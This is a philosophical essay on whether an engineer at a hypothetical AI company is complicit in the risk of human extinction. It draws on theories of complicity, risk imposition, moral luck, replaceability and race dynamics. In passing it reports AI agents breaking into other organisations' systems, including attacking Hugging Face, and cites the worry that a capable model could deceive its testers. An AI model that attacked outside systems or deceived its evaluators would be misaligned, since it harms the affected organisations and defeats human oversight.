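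Being accountable doesn't make a crewman a murderer. According to the post on Kutz, nobody should accuse individual crewmen of homicide, but they owe the dead regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and someone who was at home in Iowa that night does not. There would be something wrong with a crewman who said he didn't care about the victims because his plane hadn't been needed.

If A's system killed everyone, Kutz's principle would make Ana accountable for the whole extinction, even if A could have managed without her. But it wouldn't make her accountable for what B's or C's system did, because she has no common project with their staff. The post includes a harder case, in which speeding drivers on the motorway around Washington together cause about one death a day. They aren't trying to do anything together, so it is unclear whether any of them is complicit.

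In the Dresden example, each crew's bombs were among the causes on the NESS test, even though the other 999 planes would have been enough. The example therefore doesn't prove that people can be responsible for something they didn't help to cause. Kutz's view differs from the causal one when a member's work has no effect. Suppose A deletes Ana's code before it trains the system that kills everyone. Ana isn't a cause of the extinction, but she meant to take part and did, so Kutz would presumably still hold her accountable. A bomber crew whose bombs all failed to explode would seem no better than the crews whose bombs went off, which supports Kutz's view, even if holding Ana accountable may sound harsh.

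### "I only work in the lab"

Employees often say that their job is too narrow to count as taking part in anything larger. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them in land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he disapproves of its aims. Kutz also discusses Miriam, who has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on Defense Department-funded technology that is likely to end up in weapons. She claims that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she couldn't sincerely separate the two.

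Pauer-Studer doubts that last step. Some people deceive themselves so well that they could keep the two apart for a whole career, and being good at self-deception shouldn't excuse anyone. She suggests looking at the job instead of the person's state of mind. A basketball player can break a rule now and then, but if he rejects the rules that make the game basketball, he is no longer a basketball player. A professional role similarly depends on the aims and rules of the organisation it belongs to. If an employee's harmless description of her work doesn't fit those aims, it fails however sincerely she believes it.

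Ana writes software for moving data between chips. A pays for that software because it wants to train more powerful models, and an engineer who refused to serve that aim would soon lose the job.

This also gives a better reason to treat Ana differently from A's caterer than comparing two tiny probabilities. Ana's job exists only because A is trying to build superintelligence, while the caterer's job would be much the same at an insurance company.

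However, the crews over Dresden meant to set fire to the city, whereas nobody at A means to kill anyone. Kutz's principle covers harms that a group causes as well as wrongs that it does, so Ana might be accountable for an extinction that nobody intended. But if everyone survives, there may be no harm for her to answer for. Whether she has taken part in a wrong then depends on whether it is wrong in itself to take a 10% risk of killing everyone.

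### Scoring Ana's complicity

Kutz's principle covers who is accountable but not how much blame each participant deserves. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing in a way that causes it or could have caused it. It distinguishes complicity from committing a wrong together, where the participants are co-principals and each bears full responsibility for the result.

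*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, counts the getaway driver in a bank robbery as a co-principal because he adopts the gang's plan and carries out part of it. It also counts consultants as co-principals if they install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. In its third example, a researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm contributes to any later misuse of it but doesn't take part in that misuse.

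Ana is more like the consultants if the wrong is building a system that might kill everyone, since she would be building it to A's plan. If the wrong is the executives' decision to release the system, she is only a contributor. On that more lenient reading, her blame depends on four factors:

| Factor | What it covers | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Badness | How bad the main wrong is | As bad as any wrong could be if everyone dies, and a 10% gamble with their lives if they survive |
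| Responsibility | Whether she acts voluntarily, and whether she knows that she is contributing and that the project is wrong | High, since nobody forces her and she has read the warnings, though she may doubt that the project is wrong |
| Contribution | How central her work is, how close it comes to the harm, whether anyone can undo it, and whether she helped to make the plan | Low, since she is one of 1,000, A could still delete her code, and she had no say in the plan |
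| Shared purpose | How far she has the same aims as the wrongdoers | Complete if the aim is superintelligence, and none if it is extinction |

Ana's contribution might be slightly larger than the table suggests. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution potentially essential if the wrong could have happened in some way that required it. A back-up assassin makes such a contribution even if the first assassin succeeds. If A needs only 900 of its 1,000 staff, Ana is in a similar position, because enough of her colleagues might have left that A would have needed her.

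She also can't escape responsibility by choosing not to learn about the subject. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, which applies the framework to fertility treatment, explains that a contributor can be responsible through culpable ignorance as well as knowledge, and needn't share the wrongdoer's purpose.

The summary combines the factors in a formula:

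blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero, because his responsibility is zero and it multiplies both terms. Ana's result depends heavily on how people describe A's purpose. Suppose we score every factor from 0 to 1, and give her 1 for responsibility, 1 for badness and 0.001 for contribution. Her blame is then 0.001 if she doesn't share the wrongdoers' purpose and 1.001, about a thousand times as much, if she does.

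If badness were measured in deaths instead, the first term would become 8 billion × 0.001, or 8 million, and Ana's purpose would hardly matter. The formula also leaves badness out of its second term, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's. The formula is useful as a list of what to consider, but we can't use it to work out how much blame Ana deserves until someone justifies the scales.

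Lepora and Goodin also discuss people who contribute to one wrong to prevent a worse one. They think an aid agency may be right to hand supplies to a warlord when it must do so to keep people from starving, but that it should admit it is contributing to something wrong. Someone who joined A to make its systems safer could likewise defend joining while admitting the same. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic while openly acknowledging that its technology might destroy humanity's future.

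### Whether to stigmatise people who work on AI

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks people who fear extinction have been far too polite to those who risk causing it. In an online discussion in 2025, he argued that they should morally stigmatise anyone who works on superintelligence, funds it or lobbies for it, because moral judgements are usually about people and seldom about competitive pressures or technologies. He reasoned that you would denounce someone who threatened your children, and that critics who call the work reckless but stay friendly with the people doing it sound as though they don't believe what they say. He would also stigmatise the companies' safety staff, whose work he regarded as publicity. He wanted to offer all of these people a way back if they left and told the public what they had seen.

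An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable replied that most people in the industry are either well-meaning or morally unremarkable. The employee agreed that many might be guilty of negligence or wilful ignorance, but thought most people would fail in the same way by default. Miller pointed out that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas superintelligence could kill 8 billion. The employee answered that such calculations are little help in judging the character of someone who doesn't share the beliefs behind them.

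Miller compares actual deaths with possible ones, so the possible deaths need to be weighted by their probability. In Ana's example, A adds 648 million expected deaths, as many as tobacco causes in 81 years. The comparison therefore still supports Miller if the risk is anywhere near that large. But the employee is right that blame depends partly on what people believe, and Miller replied that AI staff, unlike most workers in harmful industries, have already heard the arguments. Ana certainly has, and she could defend herself only by arguing that her work makes extinction less likely.

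The employee made that defence too, but put the chance that the work was a terrible mistake at about one in four. Someone who does the work with that belief knowingly risks other people's lives, and good intentions don't establish that he is entitled to do so.

Other people in the discussion wanted to condemn the work without calling the workers evil, since a person can do something terrible at work and behave decently otherwise. An alignment researcher at OpenAI found the comparisons with Nazis abhorrent and said they made him less willing to talk to the people making them. His reaction is a reason to doubt that stigma would persuade anyone, though people can deserve criticism that doesn't persuade them.

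### Risk without harm

A driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody still seems to wrong the children on the pavement, even if none of them notices him.

It is harder to say what the children have lost. The risk itself may be a harm, though a risk of death that never materializes seems quite unlike an injury. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek suggests that imposing a risk takes away safe options. If someone hides traps in a field, a person who crosses it without stepping on one has still lost the option of walking there safely. This fits Ana's case well, because people could not escape her system anywhere on Earth.

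*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives an example closer to what companies do. You are in a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision, then still to come, about whether to release GPT-5. He admits that nobody knows the probability in the AI case and that the benefits are much larger than saving five minutes. But the stakes are also much larger, and the people put at risk are not asked, as the taxi passengers were.

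The main difficulty for a right against risk is that almost everything people do puts others at some risk. A driver might hit a pedestrian, and a cook might start a fire that spreads to the flat next door. If everyone had a right not to be put at risk, almost no action would be permissible, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, responds that a theory of rights must also protect the people who create risks, since they have lives to lead too. Several proposals try to separate permissible risks from impermissible ones, and most of them count against A.

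One justification for imposing risk is that people may exchange risks on fair terms. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly fits this description, since most of the people whom drivers endanger also travel by road or rely on deliveries. The risks from AI go almost entirely in one direction, from a few thousand employees of AI companies to 8 billion people who don't endanger them in any similar way.

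A defender of A could reply that everyone would benefit if superintelligence cured diseases or slowed ageing. That might make the gamble attractive to a man of 85, who may not have long to live without it. His granddaughter has far more to lose, so a system that is a good bet for him may still be unfair to her.

Another proposal is to ask for consent. Häggström finds that the rule of informed consent that doctors follow doesn't work for large projects. No such project could go ahead if every person had a veto. Without a veto, some people would have no way to opt out, so Hansson would deny that this was informed consent. Häggström would settle for collective consent through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, but he wrote in August 2025 that nothing of the kind existed. Even a perfect American election would leave out about 95% of the people at risk.

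Compensation is a third possibility. Endörfer argues that banning highly beneficial activities would sacrifice a great deal, and that requiring compensation for the harm they cause is a compromise. But nobody could collect compensation after an extinction. If A paid everyone beforehand at $1 million per expected death, it would owe $648 trillion for its 648 million expected deaths, roughly five times what the world produces in a year.

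*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a related rule that it is wrong to impose a risk of more harm than people could realistically repair. Risking extinction clearly breaks this rule, but so does risking a single death on the road. A strict version of the rule would therefore bring back the problem of paralysis.

The last proposal is a threshold below which risks are permissible. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold should be. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Aaronson accepts this risk because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might save people from them.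 Häggström gives no figure for his own limit but thinks it is far below the present risk. He also warns against applying the limit to one model at a time. If every new model carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

### Whose risk it is

By Aaronson's standard, A's 10% risk is much too high, but Ana's own work adds only 0.01 percentage points and would pass easily. So would the work of each of her 999 colleagues. If we judged them one at a time, A would be imposing an unacceptable risk although nobody there was doing anything unacceptable. Similarly, A could split into six independent firms with a risk of about 1.7% each, and all six would pass.

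Lowering the threshold until Ana failed wouldn't solve this, because A could always hire more people and give each less to do. So the threshold has to apply to what people do together.

Ana's contribution is not small compared with everyday risks. If her post would otherwise stay empty, she raises every living person's chance of dying by 81 in a million. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 150 in every million, so she would add as much to the average person's risk as more than six months of road accidents.

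It is also misleading to say that she imposes a risk of 81 in a million by herself. If she wrote the same code at home and showed it to nobody, it would endanger no one. It is dangerous only because A combines it with other people's work and a great many chips. It is better to say that she takes part in imposing a 10% risk. She may still deserve less blame than the chief executive, since Lepora and Goodin's factors can distinguish between them, but she should consider the 10% risk when she asks whether the project is a wrong.

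Combining the two ideas helps both. People who object to taking part need to identify a wrong that Ana takes part in, and a 10% gamble with the lives of people who haven't agreed to it is a good candidate even if nobody dies. Her knowing participation also gives people who object to imposing risk a reason to connect one engineer with a danger that only a company could create.

### The Trinity test

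At least once before, people knowingly took what they thought might be a small chance of killing everyone. In July 1945, the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. Some of the project's physicists had worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere.

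Häggström describes how three physicists, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, studied whether a nuclear test could set the atmosphere on fire and found this very unlikely. But they ended their report by saying that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". The test went ahead, and physicists now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire.

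The report is dated 1946, a year after the test, so it isn't direct evidence of what the project's leaders had read when they went ahead. It does suggest that three experts still didn't consider the question fully settled.

According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, told her years later that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, disputed her account. If that limit is reasonable, A's 10% is more than 30,000 times the acceptable risk, and even Ana's 81 in a million is 27 times the acceptable risk.

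Blame depends on what people had reason to believe when they acted. The atmosphere could never have ignited, so if a risk is a real chance in the world, the physicists imposed none. In that sense, a man who pulls the trigger of a gun without checking whether it is loaded also imposes no risk if it happens to be empty, but he has clearly done something wrong. Likewise, A's 10% may only reflect ignorance about a system that was always going to be safe, but the staff can't defend themselves with facts they didn't have.

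Häggström compares Trinity with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that more research was needed to understand these risks fully. It released the model anyway. The wording is similar in the two cases, but a fire in the atmosphere would have killed everyone, while an AI system that could copy itself would still have had to do much more to cause extinction.

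The comparison also understates one difficulty with AI. The physicists had a definite question about how nuclei behave, which more calculation and measurement could answer. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Häggström points out that a capable model might deceive the people testing it, in which case good test results wouldn't show that it was safe.

### If humanity survives

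People tend to forgive risks that turn out well. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed this in 1976 under the name "moral luck". Suppose two equally drunk men drive home along similar roads. One hits and kills a child who runs in front of his car, while the other gets home without incident. Most people blame the first man more, and courts punish him far more severely, even though the only difference between the two is whether a child ran into the road, which neither man controlled.

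Ana's case has the same structure. She does the same work with the same knowledge whether A's system turns out to be lethal or harmless. If people are to blame only for what they control, she is equally to blame either way. In the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's terms, the unlucky driver is responsible for *more things* than the lucky one, because he is responsible for a death, but he isn't *more responsible*. If everyone died, Ana would be responsible for the extinction as well as the risk, but she wouldn't be a worse person or have made a worse choice.

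If people got full blame for gambling with humanity's existence only when extinction followed, nobody would ever get it, however large the gamble. Anyone in a position to judge Ana will be alive, so the gamble will not have caused extinction, at least so far. This is a problem for judging her by the outcome, though some people will still feel that causing 8 billion deaths must be worse than merely risking them.

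Humanity's survival might properly affect the judgement because it is evidence about the risk. If A ran its system for twenty years and nothing went wrong, that would be some reason to think 10% was too high. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because anyone alive to examine the record will find that humanity survived, however high the risk was. Ana also has to decide before the evidence exists, and learning later that the risk was low doesn't excuse having taken it, just as discovering that a gun was empty doesn't excuse the person who fired it without checking.

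### Postericide

Criminal law can punish dangerous conduct, such as drunk driving, even when it harms nobody. The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon has proposed extending this approach with a new international crime, *postericide*, which she defines as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction. She developed the idea with climate change in mind, but her definition is not limited to one kind of danger.

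The proposal avoids two of the problems with judging extinction, because a court could act before extinction happened and could convict a defendant even if humanity had survived by luck. The threshold problem remains, because the court would have to decide whether a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone is "fit" to do so, and how to establish the 10%.

The most obvious defendant at A would be the chief executive. He controls the project, and if he has said publicly that it might kill everyone, he can hardly claim he didn't know the risk. Board members who approved the release would be in a similar position. An executive who sincerely believed the risk was negligible would be harder to convict, since recklessness usually requires awareness of the danger. This creates an awkward incentive to keep quiet, because the companies whose leaders talk openly about extinction would be the easiest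 to prosecute.

Ana's own conduct isn't capable of causing extinction, so a prosecutor would probably have to charge her with assisting someone else's crime. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if they act for the purpose of making it easier to commit. Ana's purpose is to help A build superintelligence, so she lacks the required purpose if the crime is causing extinction. If the crime is running a project that might cause extinction, she arguably has it, but so does almost everyone else on the technical staff. Some other international courts have convicted people who merely knew that they were assisting a crime, and by that standard A's chip supplier might be guilty as well.

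A court that wanted to deter the gamble would have little reason to go that far, because it could stop A by prosecuting the few people who can cancel the project. That would be a sensible use of criminal law, but it wouldn't show that the engineers had done nothing wrong, since courts often leave minor participants alone for practical reasons.

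## Whether “someone else would have done it” is an excuse

Ana could admit that she would be taking part in a dangerous gamble and still defend herself. If she turned the job down, she might say, A would hire somebody else, and 8 billion people would be no safer. Her argument goes like this:

1. If Ana refuses the job, someone else will take it and do the same work.
2. So humanity is in as much danger if she refuses as if she accepts.
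3. An act isn't wrong because of a danger that would be just as great without it.
4. So the danger of extinction doesn't make it wrong for her to take the job.

Line 1 is a claim about the labour market, and line 3 is a claim about morality. People who measure responsibility by the difference someone makes accept line 3, so they can only dispute line 1. Everyone else can reject line 3, and then it doesn't matter how many other people would take Ana's job.

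Strictly speaking, "someone else would have done it" is a justification and not an excuse. An excuse admits that an act was wrong but denies that the person is to blame, as with the bank teller held at gunpoint. Ana claims that she would be doing nothing wrong. If that claim fails, the existence of a substitute doesn't excuse her either, because it doesn't force her to act or mislead her about the danger.

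### The chemist and his keener rival

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of argument in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He separated the claim that one person's effect is too small to matter from the claim that one person has no effect because somebody else would act instead. He argued against the first claim with a story much like that of the harmless torturers. In Glover's story, 100 bandits rob 100 villagers of their lunch by each taking one bean from every bowl.

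Glover was more sympathetic to the claim about substitutes. If the substitute would do the same thing, someone who judges acts by their results has to look for a reason to refuse in side effects, such as the example a refusal sets. Glover was suspicious of refusing regardless of the results, an attitude he connected with Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. A person who thinks like this may care more about keeping his hands clean than about the people who will suffer.

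Bernard Williams had published the best-known example two years earlier, in an attack on utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that counts only well-being. In the example, George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the work will continue anyway and the post will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster.

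George has a better argument for accepting than Ana does, because the work will happen more slowly if he does it. Ana can say only that it will happen anyway. A utilitarian has to tell George to take the job. Williams replied that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do if we stand aside. He thought asking George to treat his deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation was an attack on his integrity.

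Williams thought other considerations could outweigh integrity. In his companion example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will let the others go if a visitor, Jim, shoots one of them. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. Jim would certainly save nineteen people standing in front of him, while George would slow a research programme that may never hurt anyone.

The colleague also overlooks what the keener chemist will do if George takes the job. If other weapons laboratories are hiring, he will work at one of them with the same zeal, and George's decision will have increased the number of weapons scientists by one.

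In a harsher version, a Twitter poll asked people whether they would become concentration camp guards if they could get away with being only 90% as brutal as their colleagues. *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the poll to explain an unease about supporting the less dangerous AI company. If one company's product is 90% likely to end the world and another's is 80% likely to take it over, supporting the second might have better results and still seem like endorsing evil. The unease concerns a "deontological bar", a rule against a kind of act that holds even when breaking it would do some good. The post argues that such a rule applies only to people who believe the company is likely to cause great harm. Ana takes the warnings seriously, so this argument doesn't excuse her.

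### The doomsday-machine dispute

In 2025, Mikhail Samin criticised Anthropic's staff in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that ordinary professional ethics forbids people to keep releasing the most advanced technology when their own colleagues, including the chief executive, think it has a double-digit percentage chance of causing human extinction. A long argument followed, mostly between Ben Pace, an administrator of the forum, and Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind.

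Nanda wanted to judge actions by their consequences, especially when the stakes are this high. If an action made extinction less likely, he favoured it. Pace agreed that consequences are what matter in the end, but he thought people get better consequences by keeping certain rules, because they can't foresee most of what their acts will lead to. Suppose an assassin plans to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other. Pace thought a court should still convict you of murder if you accept. He thought competing to build an extinction machine was wrong in the same way, even if you are slightly more likely than your rivals to stop in time.

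Nanda distinguished racing to build superintelligence from murder. If you don't murder someone, he lives, but if you don't race, somebody else may build superintelligence and everyone may die anyway. Pace answered that this can be true of murder too. If several people are planning to kill Bob, it is still wrong for you to kill him, even by a method slightly less likely to work. Pace concluded that it is likewise wrong to build a doomsday machine, even if other people are building them.

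The Bob example is a good reason to reject line 3 of Ana's argument. Bob is no safer if you stay out of it, and killing him is still murder. Most people would probably react the same way to an AI company. Another participant in Samin's thread doubted that the public would be satisfied to hear that other companies were already risking everyone's lives and that Anthropic had added relatively little to the risk. So anyone who thinks replaceability justifies work on AI has to explain how that work differs from killing Bob.

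Nanda's explanation was that nobody at Anthropic intends to kill anyone. He preferred to compare the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The operation could kill the patient, but on balance it makes his death less likely. Pace replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. If she operates without it and he dies, his family can sue her, and his illness won't be a defense.

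Surgeons sometimes operate without asking when a patient is unconscious and would die if they waited, because they presume he would agree. But humanity isn't unconscious, and somebody could ask it. It also isn't ill, since nobody will die of superintelligence if nobody builds it. It is more like a healthy patient whose life is threatened only by a queue of surgeons, each of whom insists on operating because the next one is clumsier. If he can't get away from them, he might prefer the most careful one, but he could fairly expect her to do everything she can to stop the others from operating.

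### Asking to be stopped

Pace allowed exceptions of roughly this kind. He thought it might be acceptable, or at least only "morally murky", for a company to risk building a doomsday machine if it loudly said it was doing so, told the public to shut down the whole industry, including itself, and lobbied hard for that. He also described a company that would use its position to warn people of the danger and would never develop or release the most advanced systems. Its staff would all promise not to do so elsewhere. He said no existing project looked like either company.

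Nanda concluded that they agreed after all and were "just arguing over price", since both accepted that good enough reasons could justify the work. Another participant replied that begging the public to stop you is more like asking for consent than having a very good reason to go ahead, because people then know what you are doing and can refuse. Nanda found this reasonable but doubted it would work well in practice, because governments often fail to act and often don't do what an informed public would want. Pace thought Nanda was still missing the main idea, that people shouldn't trust their own calculations when those calculations support crossing a line like this.

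The consent reply seems too generous to the company. A driver who announces that he is about to speed past a school, and whom nobody stops, doesn't have the children's permission. Public warnings make a company more honest and give governments a chance to act, which are good reasons to prefer it to one that says nothing, but they don't turn other people's failure to act into agreement.

Nanda also tested Pace's rule on nuclear weapons, where it seems to require a country to disarm even if its enemies don't. Nanda supports mutual disarmament, but he doesn't think a country should disarm alone. Pace partly accepted the rule's implication. He said that if he believed nuclear winter was a serious threat to humanity's existence, he might think a country should disarm alone, and that it should at least campaign aggressively for everyone to disarm.

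A reply elsewhere in Samin's thread rejects the comparison. A country wants nuclear weapons because its enemy could otherwise wipe it out, and once both sides have them, neither wants to use them. An AI company makes money by building a more capable system and puts everyone at risk, including its own staff. The difference is real, because nuclear weapons can deter an enemy without being fired, while an AI company gets nothing from a system it never runs.

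### If the other company is twice as dangerous

Someone else in the thread illustrated the case for staying in the race with numbers. Suppose a person at Anthropic believes the chance of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic builds the AI first and 30% if another company does. Comparing the two figures seems to favor Anthropic trying to win, but it leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the AI.

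Let f be the company's chance of being first if it stays in the race, and let n be the chance that nobody builds the AI if it quits. Assume for now that somebody is certain to build it if the company stays, and that only the first system matters. The risk is then

0.15f + 0.30(1 − f) if the company stays, and

0.30(1 − n) if it quits.

Staying is safer only if n is less than half of f.

| Chance that nobody builds it if the company quits | Risk if it quits | Safer choice if it was certain to be first (15% risk) | Safer choice if it had a one-in-three chance (25% risk) |
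|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | Stay | Stay |
| 10% | 27% | Stay | Stay |
| 20% | 24% | Stay | Quit |
| 40% | 18% | Stay | Quit |
| 60% | 12% | Quit | Quit |

So a company that is certain to win should stay unless its withdrawal would give the world a better than even chance of avoiding the technology. A company with two equally strong rivals should quit if that chance is above one in six. Pace thinks people too readily treat this chance as zero, although governments could ban training runs above a certain size. He compares them to a general who will never take responsibility for starting a war because he says that war is inevitable and that the only question is how quickly it ends.

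A reply in the thread pointed out that the other companies might carry on even after Anthropic had built its system. If a rival then took its own 30% risk, the total would be

1 − 0.85 × 0.70 = 40.5%,

which is worse than leaving the rival to build alone. The person who had proposed the numbers answered that being first could still influence how people use the technology and what rules governments make. That is possible, but it would have to influence them a lot. The rival's risk would need to fall from 30% to below about 17.6% before the careful company had made anyone safer.

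Staying in the race might also make the other companies hurry. If a company with a one-in-three chance of being first pushed its rivals' risk up from 30% to 37.5%, that would cancel the whole benefit of its being more careful. The staff of every company may also sincerely believe that theirs is the one with the 15% risk, and they can't all be right.

### Replacing Ana and replacing company A

An employee can't simply reuse her company's argument that someone else would have done it. Whether A can replace Ana depends on who else would take the job, while whether other companies would replace A depends on its rivals, its investors and whoever gets its chips.

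Suppose A would struggle to fill Ana's post, but if A closed, its staff, chips and customers would go to B and C. If this raised the risk at each of them from 10% to 15%, the total risk would be 1 − 0.85² = 27.75%, slightly more than the 27.1% with A still open. Closing A would then not reduce the risk, even though Ana is hard to replace. Suppose instead that A could fill her post in a week, but nobody would take over A's work if it closed. Ana's refusal alone would achieve nothing, but if the whole staff refused, the total risk would fall by 8.1 percentage points.

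In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) believes on balance that Anthropic does more good than harm, partly because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without the company. He warns that a fair comparison must include what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. But he doesn't think this decides whether he should work there. As a first approximation, an employee should expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, but some people's work pushes in a better direction than the organisation's.

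If company A replaces Ana with an engineer from company B, B has a vacancy, which it may fill with somebody from company C. The chain ends when a company hires someone from outside the field or leaves a post empty. If the three companies are equally dangerous, only that last step affects the total risk.

Economists have a simple way to estimate what happens at the end. Let s measure how strongly the number of people willing to do this work responds to pay, and let d measure how strongly the companies' hiring does. If one person withdraws from a competitive labour market, total employment falls by about

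d ÷ (s + d).

If higher pay attracts few extra engineers, s is small and the field loses almost a whole person when Ana refuses. If the companies will fill their posts at nearly any salary, d is small and the field loses almost nobody. If s and d are equal, the field loses half a person, so her refusal would have about half the effect of leaving a post permanently empty.

Pay is mixed evidence on this. According to one informal estimate from 2025, Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers about $550,000 a year. It would have little need to offer that much if equally good candidates were plentiful, which suggests that s is small. But the salary also suggests that AI companies will pay almost anything for the staff they want, which would make d small too.

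### What happens when people leave

Leading researchers are probably much harder to replace than Ana. One participant in Samin's thread said that a handful of people often make an AI company's breakthroughs, working on something that is unpopular until it succeeds. The participant gave the example of Alec Radford, who did much of the early work on OpenAI's GPT models, and doubted that anyone else would have picked up the idea a month later if he had dropped it.

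Another participant gave the example of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in 2024. Many people had been experimenting with similar methods, but it took OpenAI's demonstration to make other companies invest heavily in them. The same participant guessed that human-level AI would take five to ten years longer if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped.

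Guesses like these are hard to check. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a model comparable to o1 only about four months after o1 came out. This suggests that people who can copy something that works are easier to find than people who can first show that it works. An ordinary engineer like Ana is more likely to be one of the copiers.

Most individual departures don't visibly affect the work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build an atomic bomb, and his colleagues finished the American bomb the following summer. He had far more influence afterwards as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Coxon's resignation may be similar. Anthropic can presumably find someone else to work on pretraining, but Hubinger and Marks spoke out after he left.

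Even the person who leaves may not know what difference it made. A machine-learning researcher in Samin's thread had decided about ten years earlier not to advance AI capabilities. The researcher had several good ideas years before other people did, but if they had pursued them, they might have carried them out badly or spent the time on worse ideas.

A departure can also speed up the AI race. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021, adding another company that develops frontier AI.

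Groups are harder to replace than individuals. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google couldn't easily have replaced that many staff, and it decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors.

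### Whether rivals speed up when one company holds back

Nanda expected that if Anthropic alone stopped, the other companies would continue much as before. Pace disagreed. He couldn't think of another company that had shut down a business worth billions for fear of causing extinction, and he thought the shock of Anthropic doing so would make the public and the staff of other AI companies take the danger more seriously.

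Nobody has tried anything so drastic, but OpenAI and Anthropic took smaller pauses in 2026. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier kinds of training. Late in September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped a release planned for October.

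Two days later, Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, but it must have been working on the model for months, so the announcement doesn't show that it sped up. Anthropic may have paused because its own models had also broken into other organisations' systems, rather than to follow OpenAI. These pauses were too short to test either prediction, since a rival could hardly change its plans much in a few weeks.

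*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is Ana's argument applied to a company, and it makes each rival's progress a reason for Anthropic to continue.

In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of its progress. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to bring in outside evaluators. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

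### Refusing together

The belief that someone else would build a dangerous AI anyway can help make itself true. *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes a person who could cancel the largest AI model so far. This person thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is the one that threatens humanity, and values humanity's future less than ten times as much as their own career, which cancelling would badly damage. To them, the expected loss from going ahead is less than a tenth of a career, which is smaller than the damage from cancelling, so they go ahead. If they also believe that someone else would build the model anyway, even that small expected loss seems to disappear. When many people reason like this, all of them may go ahead, including people who would have stopped if the decision had been theirs alone.

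This suggests that people who continue only because the others do should all refuse together. If A, B and C did so, the risk in Ana's example would fall from 27.1% to zero. The most ambitious version of this reply doesn't require them to agree on anything beforehand. It holds that people who reason in the same way will tend to reach the same decision, so each should choose as though she were choosing for everyone in her position. That depends on how similar their reasoning is, and some people who have studied the question think one person's choice correlates very little with another's.

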